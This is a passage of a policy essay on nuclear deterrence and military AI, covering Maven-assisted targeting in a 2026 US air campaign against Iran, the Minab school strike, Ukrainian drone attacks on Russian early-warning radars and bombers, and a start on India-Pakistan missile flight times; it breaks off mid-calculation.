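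Their evidence is about "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. Nearly 3,000 American adults read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and chose whether to continue it or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and only slightly lower, at 27.6 per cent, among those told it would kill 2 million.

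The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, so the comparison helped them notice the difference. But 40 per cent now chose one of the two strikes, mostly the smaller one, which looked moderate beside the alternative. Decision-support software that draws up a list of options can therefore influence the choice even if every figure in the list is accurate.

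The experiment did not involve AI, an incoming missile or a deadline, and the participants were members of the public. It is therefore better evidence that accurate information is not enough for good decisions than that AI will overwhelm leaders. Well-designed software might also show a president less information by removing duplicates, and mark what is uncertain. Slovic and Lin's argument is most convincing for the minutes before a launch deadline, when nobody has time to ask why an option is on the list.

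### Deterring a first strike without starting a war

An attacker who hopes to destroy China's missiles in their silos must consider that the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive. Cheng thinks this would make the United States less confident of disarming China. In the model of surprise attack, even a modest chance of a quick launch could change an American leader's decision. Suppose the United States would suffer a loss of 20 if it struck first and destroyed the silos in time, 80 if it struck first but China launched before the warheads arrived, and 100 if China struck first. If there is no chance that China launches in time, an American leader strikes when a Chinese attack seems more than 20 per cent likely. If the chance is one in three, the expected loss from striking rises to 40 and the threshold to 40 per cent, so a leader who thinks an attack is 30 per cent likely waits instead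 of striking.

A force that is ready to launch on a real warning may also launch on a false one, and China's leaders would then have broken their no-first-use promise by mistake. The posture is safest if they respond very differently to real attacks and false alarms, which requires evidence that distinguishes the two. Separate satellite and radar readings can provide that evidence. Combining these readings into a single assessment that hides them would therefore make the posture more dangerous without improving deterrence.

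Even perfect sensors would not show what kind of warhead a missile carries. Cheng warns that China could mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one. American crews could make the same mistake about Chinese missiles. Erickson (2025) notes in *The Pentagon’s New China Report* that the Pentagon now lists as in service a conventionally armed version of the DF-27, which has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. The shorter-range DF-26 can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

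Each government also tends to assume the worst about the other. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) explains that Chinese analysts see American interest in limiting damage from a retaliatory strike as a plan to fight and win a nuclear war, while American strategists expect China to use its larger arsenal for coercion. Chinese leaders may see mounting warheads on missiles in a crisis as a way to protect their deterrent, but American leaders could conclude that an attack is more likely and be more tempted to strike first.

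The option to launch on warning probably makes a deliberate attack on China somewhat less likely, but relying on it would make an accidental war more likely. Which effect is larger depends on how often Chinese leaders expect to face an enemy willing to attempt a disarming strike. The added deterrence is probably small, because such a strike would already be a huge gamble when a few surviving missiles could destroy several American cities. More survivable submarines and mobile launchers would deter the same attack without requiring a decision in minutes. The United States can partly influence which of these China relies on, since Zhang expects the size of the buildup to depend heavily on American missile defences and on weapons that threaten China's forces.

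## Maven and the American air campaign against Iran in 2026

China wants to be able to launch on warning partly because it fears that American weapons could destroy its missiles on the ground. The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 showed how fast the United States can find and strike targets. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the campaign is only indirect evidence about nuclear deterrence. It is better evidence about the roles of software and people when a military tries to hit a thousand targets in a day.

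### From drone video to one shared map

The Pentagon calls its effort at multi-domain integration Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" refers to the different American services and "combined" to their allies. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Pentagon has worked on the idea since 2019 and hopes to build it out of many connected systems. The effort faced mundane obstacles, because radars, drones and satellites produced data in formats that did not match and officers moved targets by hand between eight or nine systems. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the work and did not track progress towards concrete goals.

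The Maven Smart System comes closest to the idea. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone video, because there was far more than anyone could watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data company, became the main contractor. The software now puts many kinds of intelligence on one map and lets officers plan and order strikes from it. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data.

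Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, but this estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

### One target, from detection to damage report

Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven system plans Iraq-scale operations with a fraction of the staff* describes how American forces might begin a search for a mobile missile launcher in Iran. If someone writes on Telegram that a launcher has just passed their house, Maven matches the message with satellite data on military radio signals from the same area.

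American doctrine divides the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To find a launcher and fix its position, image-recognition software searches drone and satellite pictures and draws a yellow box around anything that looks like one. An analyst has to confirm the label. Drones then track the launcher. If the enemy shoots one drone down, another can take over without restarting the search, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

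In the targeting step, Maven lists the aircraft and missiles that could hit the launcher and ranks them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer compares the options, chooses one and orders the strike. Maven can send the order directly to the unit that will fire. Afterwards, drones and satellites photograph the result, and Maven helps analysts assess the damage and update the target list.

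During the Iran campaign Maven also used a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. CSIS thinks such models mainly let officers question the system in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An analyst might ask where launchers have tended to hide after firing, without having to write a database query. The models can also summarise documents and suggest courses of action.

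Accounts differ on how much the language model contributed to choosing targets. The Washington Post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that "Maven, powered by Claude," suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the model scans and summarises documents and is far from making targeting decisions. Both accounts could be right, because the Post's phrase covers the whole system and older parts of Maven could have produced the coordinates. The Pentagon has since begun to replace Claude because Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

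People therefore give approval at least twice, when an analyst confirms what an object is and when an officer orders the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a statement quoted by DefenseScoop that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He was promising formal approval, but whether the officers could also exercise informed judgement depends on how long they had and what they could check. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, finds the degree of human oversight in the campaign unclear.

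### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Central Command figures in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a briefing by Cooper that put the count at 5,500 by 11 March. Pigman's *AI at war* (2026) reports a CSIS estimate that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) records that the White House then announced a total of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. That total excludes further American strikes in May and July.

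A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each can be reviewed for longer than that because armed forces review many targets at once. If 100 reviewers are on duty around the clock, they have 2,400 hours a day between them, or 2.4 hours for each target. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, using illustrative numbers of reviewers.

| Targets a day | One target every | Review time per target, 100 people on duty | Review time per target, 20 people on duty |
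|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 2 hours 24 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 500 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 4 hours 48 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 342 (the average) | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 7 hours | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| 300 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 8 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes |

The best-known claim about Maven is that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. It comes from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff. Chad Wahlquist, Palantir's chief architect for Maven, gives the same two numbers, but he is probably repeating that assessment rather than confirming it. The exercises measured how many people the work needed. Each target gets less human attention if commanders respond by cutting staff, but could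 get more if they keep the same number.

Other claims are about time. Cooper officially stated that AI can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds," but he did not name the processes. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven says that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. If the two gains multiply, ten hours of work would take 12 minutes. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells Maven, talks of compressing a kill chain from hours to seconds. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Pigman how well Maven had performed in Iran, so nobody outside has a measurement from the war.

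CSIS also calls the opening day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Cooper's comparison, in which the attack on Iran was nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If American forces managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven, the software cannot have multiplied the size of an opening strike by ten, though it may well have multiplied the speed at which a small staff can handle new targets.

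Some of the process has not become faster. CSET says daily air sorties are still planned on a decades-old 72-hour cycle, and proposes using AI to shorten it. Software that reduces one hour of analysis to a few seconds would shorten that cycle by only about an hour.

Faster work also need not mean less thought. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, an analyst could spend the whole shift on analysis and work through 33 times as many targets, giving each as much thought as before. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection from someone with a stake in Maven's reputation, but they show why the pace of work is a poor measure of how much judgement goes into it.

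Little can be concluded from the 86 seconds, mainly because officers had chosen many of the targets long before the war. Central Command keeps a database of thousands of potential targets in Iran. According to Albergotti's sources, American analysts have compiled it over decades and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers would normally check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A fixed headquarters on such a list can get months of attention before it becomes one of a thousand targets hit on the same day, while a launcher that appears on a road may get only minutes. The speed of the opening strike therefore mostly measures how many aircraft and missiles the United States could send at once.

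### The school in Minab

On the first day, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz. Bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9.40 that morning, and teachers were phoning parents to collect their children. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iran puts the death toll at 168.

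The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Amnesty International's study of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary American investigation found that the United States hit the school with a Tomahawk missile because Central Command officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

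The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a software tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its information by hand. Its automated replacement is years late. Maven was combining 179 sources of data on one map, but the analyst's finding, which would have saved the school, did not reach the target list.

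Several other checks could have caught the mistake:

- The military keeps lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office responsible for reducing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office.
- An optional procedure called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anybody ordered it for the base in Minab.
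- Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had displayed repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates.

AI's role is still uncertain. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Klare reports, as part of Central Command's preliminary assessment, that the site had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also calls AI's role unclear. RUSI thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved somewhere in tracking the target, modelling the strike or choosing the weapon. The evidence that the record was outdated is much stronger than the evidence that AI selected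 the school, and such a record would also have misled an officer working without AI.

If CNN's sources are right, this was close to the opposite of automation bias, because people overrode the software's warning. "Expediency" suggests that officials felt hurried, but they were not short of time in the way the crew of the Vincennes was. They faced no incoming missile, the United States chose when to start the war, and it had had seven years to act on the analyst's note.

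Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the error, since even an internet search turned up the school. Some targeting experts similarly want software to compare every target with public maps. This would take little time. If the check flagged one target in 20, reviewers would have had to re-examine 650 of the 13,000, or about 17 a day. But the check would have helped only if someone had to resolve each warning before the strike, and the warnings CNN describes were apparently easy to dismiss.

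Speed still affects the number of mistakes, because more targets mean more errors even if AI leaves the error rate unchanged. A process that wrongly approves one target in 1,000 would make about one such mistake on the first day of the campaign and 13 over 38 days. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, warns in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) that AI can multiply errors by orders of magnitude.

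The Pentagon does not appear to have released the findings of its probe into the school strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that senators asked for them in July. President Trump had said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November elections.

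### Can an attacker find every missile?

A state that relies on second-strike capability would worry more about its mobile launchers than about the 1,000 fixed targets. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that hiding a launcher now protects it much less, just as accurate warheads have made concrete silos less safe. Sensors now sit on more kinds of aircraft, satellite and vehicle, detect more kinds of signal, watch continuously for longer and send data faster.

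A simple calculation shows why speed matters here. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres an hour after a satellite sees it, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After five minutes it could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres, or about 20 square kilometres. Cutting the delay by a factor of 12 cuts the area to search by a factor of 144. (A launcher that has to stay on roads has fewer places to go, which helps the attacker further.)

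The argument has a weakness, because the delay in the same calculation includes the weapon's flight time. Even if analysis took no time, a launcher could travel 15 kilometres during a missile's 30-minute flight and be anywhere in an area of about 700 square kilometres when the missile landed. The attacker needs a weapon already nearby, or one that it can redirect in flight. American drones could circle over Iran after American forces had bombed its air defences, but they could not easily do that over the interior of Russia or China at the start of a war.

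Sceptics add that the defender will respond, and can build decoys, keep launchers in tunnels, move them more often, turn off their radios or jam the satellites. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers throughout the 1991 Gulf War, but investigators could not later confirm that the aircraft had destroyed any. Lieber and Press can reply that sensors have improved greatly since then, and that a poor country with few roads and few launchers cannot hide them as well as Russia can.

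The most serious objection is that a nuclear first strike has to be almost perfect. If a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one independently, the attacker would expect to miss two or three and would have only about an 8 per cent chance of destroying all 50. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, it would have a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one. Better sensors would reduce the number of survivors, but one surviving missile could destroy a city, so an attacker would have to be very confident in its sensors to take that risk.

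### What the hunt in Iran shows

Iran was in some ways an easy test for the attacker. It had no nuclear weapons to make the United States cautious, and American forces could attack its air defences for weeks. By the White House's count, they hit more than 1,500 air defence targets and more than 2,000 targets connected with command and control. Albergotti describes AI's main use as identifying unknown or moving targets, so Maven is better suited to hunting for launchers than to the fixed targets of the first day.

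The Washington Post's sources said that Maven and Claude were reducing Iran's ability to strike back. That is plausible, but a total of 13,000 targets cannot confirm it. An outsider would need to know how many launchers Iran had at the start, how many the strikes certainly destroyed and how many of the others were decoys. A fall in Iranian fire would not prove it either, because Iran might have been saving its missiles.

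Iran could still retaliate. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and other targets in several Arab countries, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. More than two months after the opening strike, it was still attacking American warships. Sandboxx, which is enthusiastic about Maven, concedes that smart targeting was not enough to reopen the strait.

This is evidence against the idea that fast, AI-assisted targeting can disarm a country, but it is weaker than it might seem. Drones are small, cheap and easy to launch, so their survival is weak evidence that American forces could not find large ballistic missile launchers. Iran also had many weapons to hide, whereas a small nuclear power might have a few dozen. But a nuclear-armed country that kept even a small part of its force through such a campaign could do far more damage than Iran did.

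### What other governments may learn

Deterrence failed on both sides. Iran's missiles and its ability to close the strait did not prevent the American and Israeli attack, and the prospect of further bombing did not stop Iran from retaliating. A shortage of decision time in Washington does not seem to have caused either failure. Trump gave the order about nine and a half hours before the first bombs fell on Tehran, after forces had spent weeks or longer preparing. AI shortened the steps after the political decision, but there is no evidence that it rushed the decision itself.

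Iran's leaders had much less time. The attackers killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of the war, and reportedly used cyberattacks to disrupt Iranian command networks and sensors before the bombing. Jones told Angelo that a strike of this speed and scale, including the killing of Khamenei, would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. He said this three days into the war, when little was known about how it had been planned. The United States had also tried to kill Saddam Hussein at the start of the 2003 invasion, without anything like Maven, and failed because he was not where American planners thought he was. Good intelligence about Khamenei's location may have mattered more in 2026 than the ability to process a thousand targets.

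Governments that expect to be attacked could draw opposite conclusions from the campaign. They could conclude that leaders and headquarters may not survive the first hour, so somebody else must be able to order retaliation. For a nuclear power, that could mean giving launch authority to officers in the field, building a system like Perimeter or planning to launch on warning, all of which make an accidental war more likely. Or they could conclude that Iran lost its leader and thousands of targets and still fought back because it had many dispersed weapons. A government that learned this would spend its money on mobile launchers, decoys and communications that keep working under attack, and could then risk waiting after an uncertain alarm.

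The first conclusion will probably be more tempting to a country with a small nuclear arsenal. An Iranian commander who has lost contact with the capital can fire a drone without risking the whole country's destruction, but a nuclear commander cannot launch a weapon so lightly. Command systems are also among the first targets of a campaign like this one. About 15 per cent of the targets in the White House's total were connected with command and control. If the United States fought a nuclear-armed state this way, entanglement could lead the enemy to mistake a conventional air campaign for the start of a nuclear strike.

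On Mearsheimer's theory, the campaign weakens conventional deterrence if it makes a quick victory look easier. American forces hit a thousand targets on the first day, but the war continued for weeks, the strait stayed closed and they were bombing Iran again in July. An attacker who studies the whole campaign should become less confident that destroying targets quickly will win a war quickly, though one who studies only the first day may become more confident.

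By January 2026 NATO was also using Maven in Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. A shared map could give governments more time to consult each other in a crisis. CSIS also describes a Maven tool that uses a language model to help officials decide what intelligence they may share with allies, which is normally a slow process. But a shared map could also make governments' judgements less independent if officers from several countries rely on the same Maven display without checking it against their own intelligence.

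## Ukrainian strikes on Russian warning radars and bombers

Unlike Iran when the United States struck it, Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons. Ukraine, which has none, has deliberately attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones targeted two of the radars that would warn Russia of a nuclear attack, and in June 2025 they destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear missiles. Specialists had long warned that attacks like these could lead to nuclear war by mistake. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and people disagree about why.

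### The radars at Armavir and Orsk

Armavir, a city in southern Russia east of Crimea, has two large Voronezh-DM early-warning radars. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, gives their range as about 6,000 kilometres and lists Crimea, the Balkans, the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf among the areas they cover. Ukrainian drones hit the site on 22 or 23 May 2024 (accounts differ). *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the radars. Outsiders still do not know whether the site has fully returned to service.

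A few days later, Ukraine used a drone to attack another radar, this one at Orsk, near Kazakhstan. An anonymous Ukrainian intelligence source claimed that the drone had flown a record 1,800 kilometres, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning System in Orenburg* (2024). Orsk is only about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, but a drone avoiding air defences could well have flown further. Satellite images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar. Liang does not mention AI guidance in describing the two attacks.

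A Ukrainian source said the radars were monitoring Ukrainian forces in the south. This is partly true of the Armavir radar. Because the Earth is curved, a ground-based radar can detect an object only within roughly 4.1 × √h kilometres, where h is the object's altitude in metres. That is about 40 kilometres for a drone at 100 metres, 410 for an aircraft at 10,000 metres and 920 for a ballistic missile at 50,000 metres. Most of Crimea is more than 400 kilometres from Armavir, so the radar could probably detect the ATACMS ballistic missiles that America had supplied, but hardly any drones or aircraft.

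James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, reached a similar conclusion from more detailed calculations. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024), he adds that ATACMS missiles were already getting through while the radar was working, so Ukraine gained little by hitting it. The radar at Orsk watches the Middle East and western China and was of no use to Russia in the war.

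Russia lost part of its radar coverage to the south at Armavir. Other radars cover the Arctic, the route American land-based missiles would take, but missiles from submarines in the Mediterranean or the Indian Ocean could come from the south. Acton thinks the warning system had enough redundancy to keep working almost as well as before. Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia’s nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do* takes a more alarmed view, because Russia lacks comprehensive satellite coverage and so depends more on its radars. Acton worried instead about what might come next, since Russia had no reason to assume that Ukraine would stop at two.

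### How a conventional strike could turn nuclear

Acton had described the general danger of entanglement six years earlier in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018). In *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019), he calls conventional strikes on radars, satellites and communications shared by nuclear and conventional forces "incidental attacks", because the damage to the nuclear system is a by-product. He also warns that sensors become more attractive targets as they take on more conventional work. Multi-domain integration adds to this risk by giving sensors more conventional work.

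An incidental attack can cause escalation if the victim misreads it. A state planning a nuclear strike might well begin by disabling the other side's warning radars, so leaders who lose one may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

It also deprives the victim of warning when warning is most needed. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, think Russia and China are especially exposed because they already fear that the United States could disarm them. If American forces attacked Russia's warning satellites, Moscow might start preparing its missiles to fire at very short notice. According to a Russian analysis summarised in Russia Matters' *Entanglement*, Moscow would probably not launch them until ground radars confirmed the attack or the enemy destroyed those radars. It could therefore treat the loss of a radar as confirmation of an attack.

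The United States plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before they can be used. This requires working sensors, and Acton also warns that US leaders who expected to lose them might attack while they still could. Acton doubts that such an operation would succeed against Russia or China, but political leaders may not know that.

In the earlier crisis example, leaders who received a satellite alarm would put the chance of a real attack at 91 per cent, but only 9 per cent if a working radar then detected nothing. Without the radar, their estimate would stay at 91 per cent.

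The strike on the radar is also evidence that an American attack may be under way. Suppose half of all American nuclear attacks would begin with such a strike, and Ukraine hits the radar on one night in 100 anyway. A strike is then 50 times more likely on a night when America is attacking than on any other. In calm times, it raises the estimated chance of an American attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,000, which is little reason to launch. In the crisis, it raises the estimate from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent. If Ukraine hit radars on one night in ten, the crisis estimate would rise to only about 5 per cent, so frequent strikes could become less alarming even while they wore down the warning system.

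### Trucks outside the airfields

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones, in an operation it called Spiderweb. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes more than 18 months of preparation. Ukrainian agents smuggled the drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on trucks. Russian drivers, who apparently did not know what they were carrying, parked near the bases. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control and the drones flew out.

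| Air base | Distance from Ukraine | Main use | Aircraft confirmed destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belaya, Siberia | Over 4,000 km | Tu-22M3 bombers | Yes |
| Olenya, in the Arctic | About 1,900 km | Tu-22M3 and Tu-95MS bombers | Yes |
| Ivanovo | About 700 km | A-50 radar aircraft | No |
| Dyagilevo | About 470 km | Crew training and repairs | No |

Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) adds a fifth target, the Ukrainka base, which escaped because the munitions exploded on the way there.

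The Security Service of Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) estimates that 12 were probably destroyed: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo aircraft. American officials estimated about ten. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports 15 destroyed aircraft in satellite images and up to 23 affected in drone footage. The counts differ partly because some include damaged aircraft. The Security Service's later anniversary statement, *June 1, 2025*, describes all 41 as "destroyed", but the images do not support that.

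Distance had protected these bombers by giving Russia time to detect an attack and shoot it down. At an illustrative speed of 150 kilometres an hour, a drone from Ukraine would need about 27 hours to reach Belaya, while one launched from, say, five kilometres away would need two minutes. Russia had moved many Tu-95MS bombers to remote Olenya, but the distance did not protect them because Ukraine had already brought the drones close to the bases by road, in disguise. The air defence crews there had almost no time to react, but the Kremlin could wait until the attack was over to choose a response.

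AI's role in these strikes is uncertain. Operators in Ukraine flew the drones by video over Russia's mobile phone network. Because the connection could lag, free autopilot software called ArduPilot kept each drone steady between commands. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* claims that some drones used AI to follow a planned route after they lost the signal, but ordinary autopilots have been able to follow routes for decades.

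Software may have helped the drones to aim. Ukrainian planners reportedly used old Soviet bombers in museums to train image-recognition software to find weak points such as fuel tanks. OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, describes the drones as AI-guided, but CSIS says there is no public confirmation that they carried out autonomous strikes with AI. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also found no direct evidence that AI steered them in the last seconds. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that "AI" here often means simple algorithms trained on narrow sets of data. It is well established that the drones were piloted remotely with an autopilot, but any greater autonomy is plausible but unproven. Aiming software would matter more if Russia shut down mobile networks around its bases, because a drone that could recognise a bomber by itself would not need the signal.

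Ukraine has continued to attack parked aircraft. *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video* (Newdick, 2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's Security Service that at least 15 were hit on airfields during 2025, a figure that presumably excludes Spiderweb. On 19 July and 28 August 2026, Ukrainian drones hit Tu-95 bombers at Engels-2, about 800 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Telegraph, says images show one bomber without its tail and another with a badly damaged wing. Analysts expect neither to fly again, and Russia has built no new Tu-95s since 1992.

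The drones used at Engels-2 have a range of about 2,000 kilometres, so their operators could send them around air defences instead of hiding them near the base. According to the account, which does not mention AI, the drones succeeded because of this range and the use of terrain.

### Russia's conditions for nuclear use

Russia publishes the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. The 2020 version, in force during the radar strikes, allowed nuclear use in response to either a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state" or a non-nuclear attack on Russia's nuclear command system. Acton wrote that the strikes had met the second condition, although he thought Russia was unlikely to respond so disproportionately.

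President Vladimir Putin approved a new version of Russia's nuclear doctrine in November 2024, as Ukraine began firing longer-range American missiles into Russia. Arms Control Today's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains that for Russia to consider nuclear use, a conventional attack now has to create only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty and territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, Russia will also treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, and it may consider nuclear use if aircraft, missiles or drones cross its border in a massive attack. The new version kept the clause on attacks that would disrupt nuclear retaliation.

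Moscow could have argued that Spiderweb met these conditions, since Ukraine has nuclear-armed supporters and the bombers belong to Russia's nuclear force. It could as easily have argued that Spiderweb did not meet them, since the drones took off inside Russia and never crossed the border. Russia Matters had already suggested that "massive" presumably excluded the limited strikes Ukraine could make. The conditions permit nuclear use but do not require it. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish institute PISM, interprets the revision as an attempt to frighten NATO governments out of helping Ukraine and sees no increased danger of nuclear use in this war.

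Russia was slow to respond publicly to the radar strikes. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator, was the first official to acknowledge them, on 25 May, and speculated that the United States might have directed them. On 3 June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and blamed Washington for failing to prevent the strikes, although the United States had told Ukraine that it was concerned.

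Peace talks followed Spiderweb almost immediately, and CEPA reports that Moscow's negotiating position did not change. Later that week Russia hit Ukrainian cities with a large conventional missile and drone attack, which its defence ministry called a response to terrorism by Kyiv. Such attacks were already common, so it is hard to tell how much of this one was retaliation.

Russia's nuclear threats did not deter Ukraine from attacking Russian nuclear forces. They probably had more influence on Washington, which for a long time barred Ukraine from using American weapons on Russian territory. Acton opposed relaxing the ban further because Ukraine, fighting for survival, was willing to run nuclear risks that were not in America's interest.

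### Why Russia held back

The boundary between conventional and nuclear war may be sturdier than the erosion argument assumes. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that the United States and other countries have struck dual-capable systems, which can deliver either kind of warhead, without causing a nuclear war. It also suggests that entanglement may deter attacks, because leaders will think such targets too risky. Ukraine's record supports the first claim but counts against the second. Its Security Service even boasted of destroying part of Russia's "nuclear triad" of missiles, submarines and bombers.

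However, Ukraine damaged only a small part of Russia's deterrent. Seven bombers are about 13 per cent of the 52 Tu-95MS that Russia was thought to have, and Ukraine did not attack the missiles and submarines that carry most of the deterrent. The limit held under gradual damage to a force that could still retaliate, but it would be much harder to maintain under an attack that put retaliation in doubt.

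Ukraine's lack of nuclear weapons made the test even easier. A strike on a radar could not be the prelude to a Ukrainian nuclear attack, so Russian leaders had little to fear unless they suspected the United States. But The National Interest's *The Perils Of Escalation With Russia Are Still Very Real* notes that Ukraine also cannot retaliate in kind, so a nuclear strike on it would be less dangerous for Russia than one on a nuclear power. That makes Russia's choice not to launch a deliberate nuclear strike more impressive, but it does not make an accidental war between nuclear powers less likely.

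Having time to wait seems to explain Russia's restraint better than Ukraine's non-nuclear status does. No missiles followed the strike on Armavir, and each quiet hour made it less likely that the strike had been the start of an American attack. Russia's other radars and most of its nuclear forces still worked, so its leaders could wait and see. Ryabkov's warning came almost two weeks after the strike. Rogozin still suspected the United States, so Ukraine's non-nuclear status was not enough by itself to rule out a misreading.

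In a war between Russia and the United States, the same radar might stop working a few minutes before missiles arrived, while other attacks were disabling satellites and communications. Russian leaders would have little chance to judge the attack by what followed. Acton asks American officials to imagine how they would react to losing one of their own warning radars. In 2018 the Trump administration explicitly threatened that it might use nuclear weapons in response to such an attack.

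## India and Pakistan: the stray missile of 2022 and the four days of May 2025

Ukraine's lack of nuclear weapons made it easier for Russia to wait after the drone strikes, but India and Pakistan are both nuclear-armed. In the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, the Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar puts India's arsenal in 2025 at about 180 warheads and Pakistan's at about 170. In May of that year, the two countries fired missiles at each other's territory, three years after an Indian missile had landed in Pakistan, apparently by accident.

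### Five minutes across the border

India's BrahMos cruise missile, which it developed with Russia, flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, or roughly 0.9 kilometres a second. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia*, an essay in The Defence Horizon Journal, gives its range as 290 to 800 kilometres. A flight of 290 kilometres takes

290 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 322 seconds,

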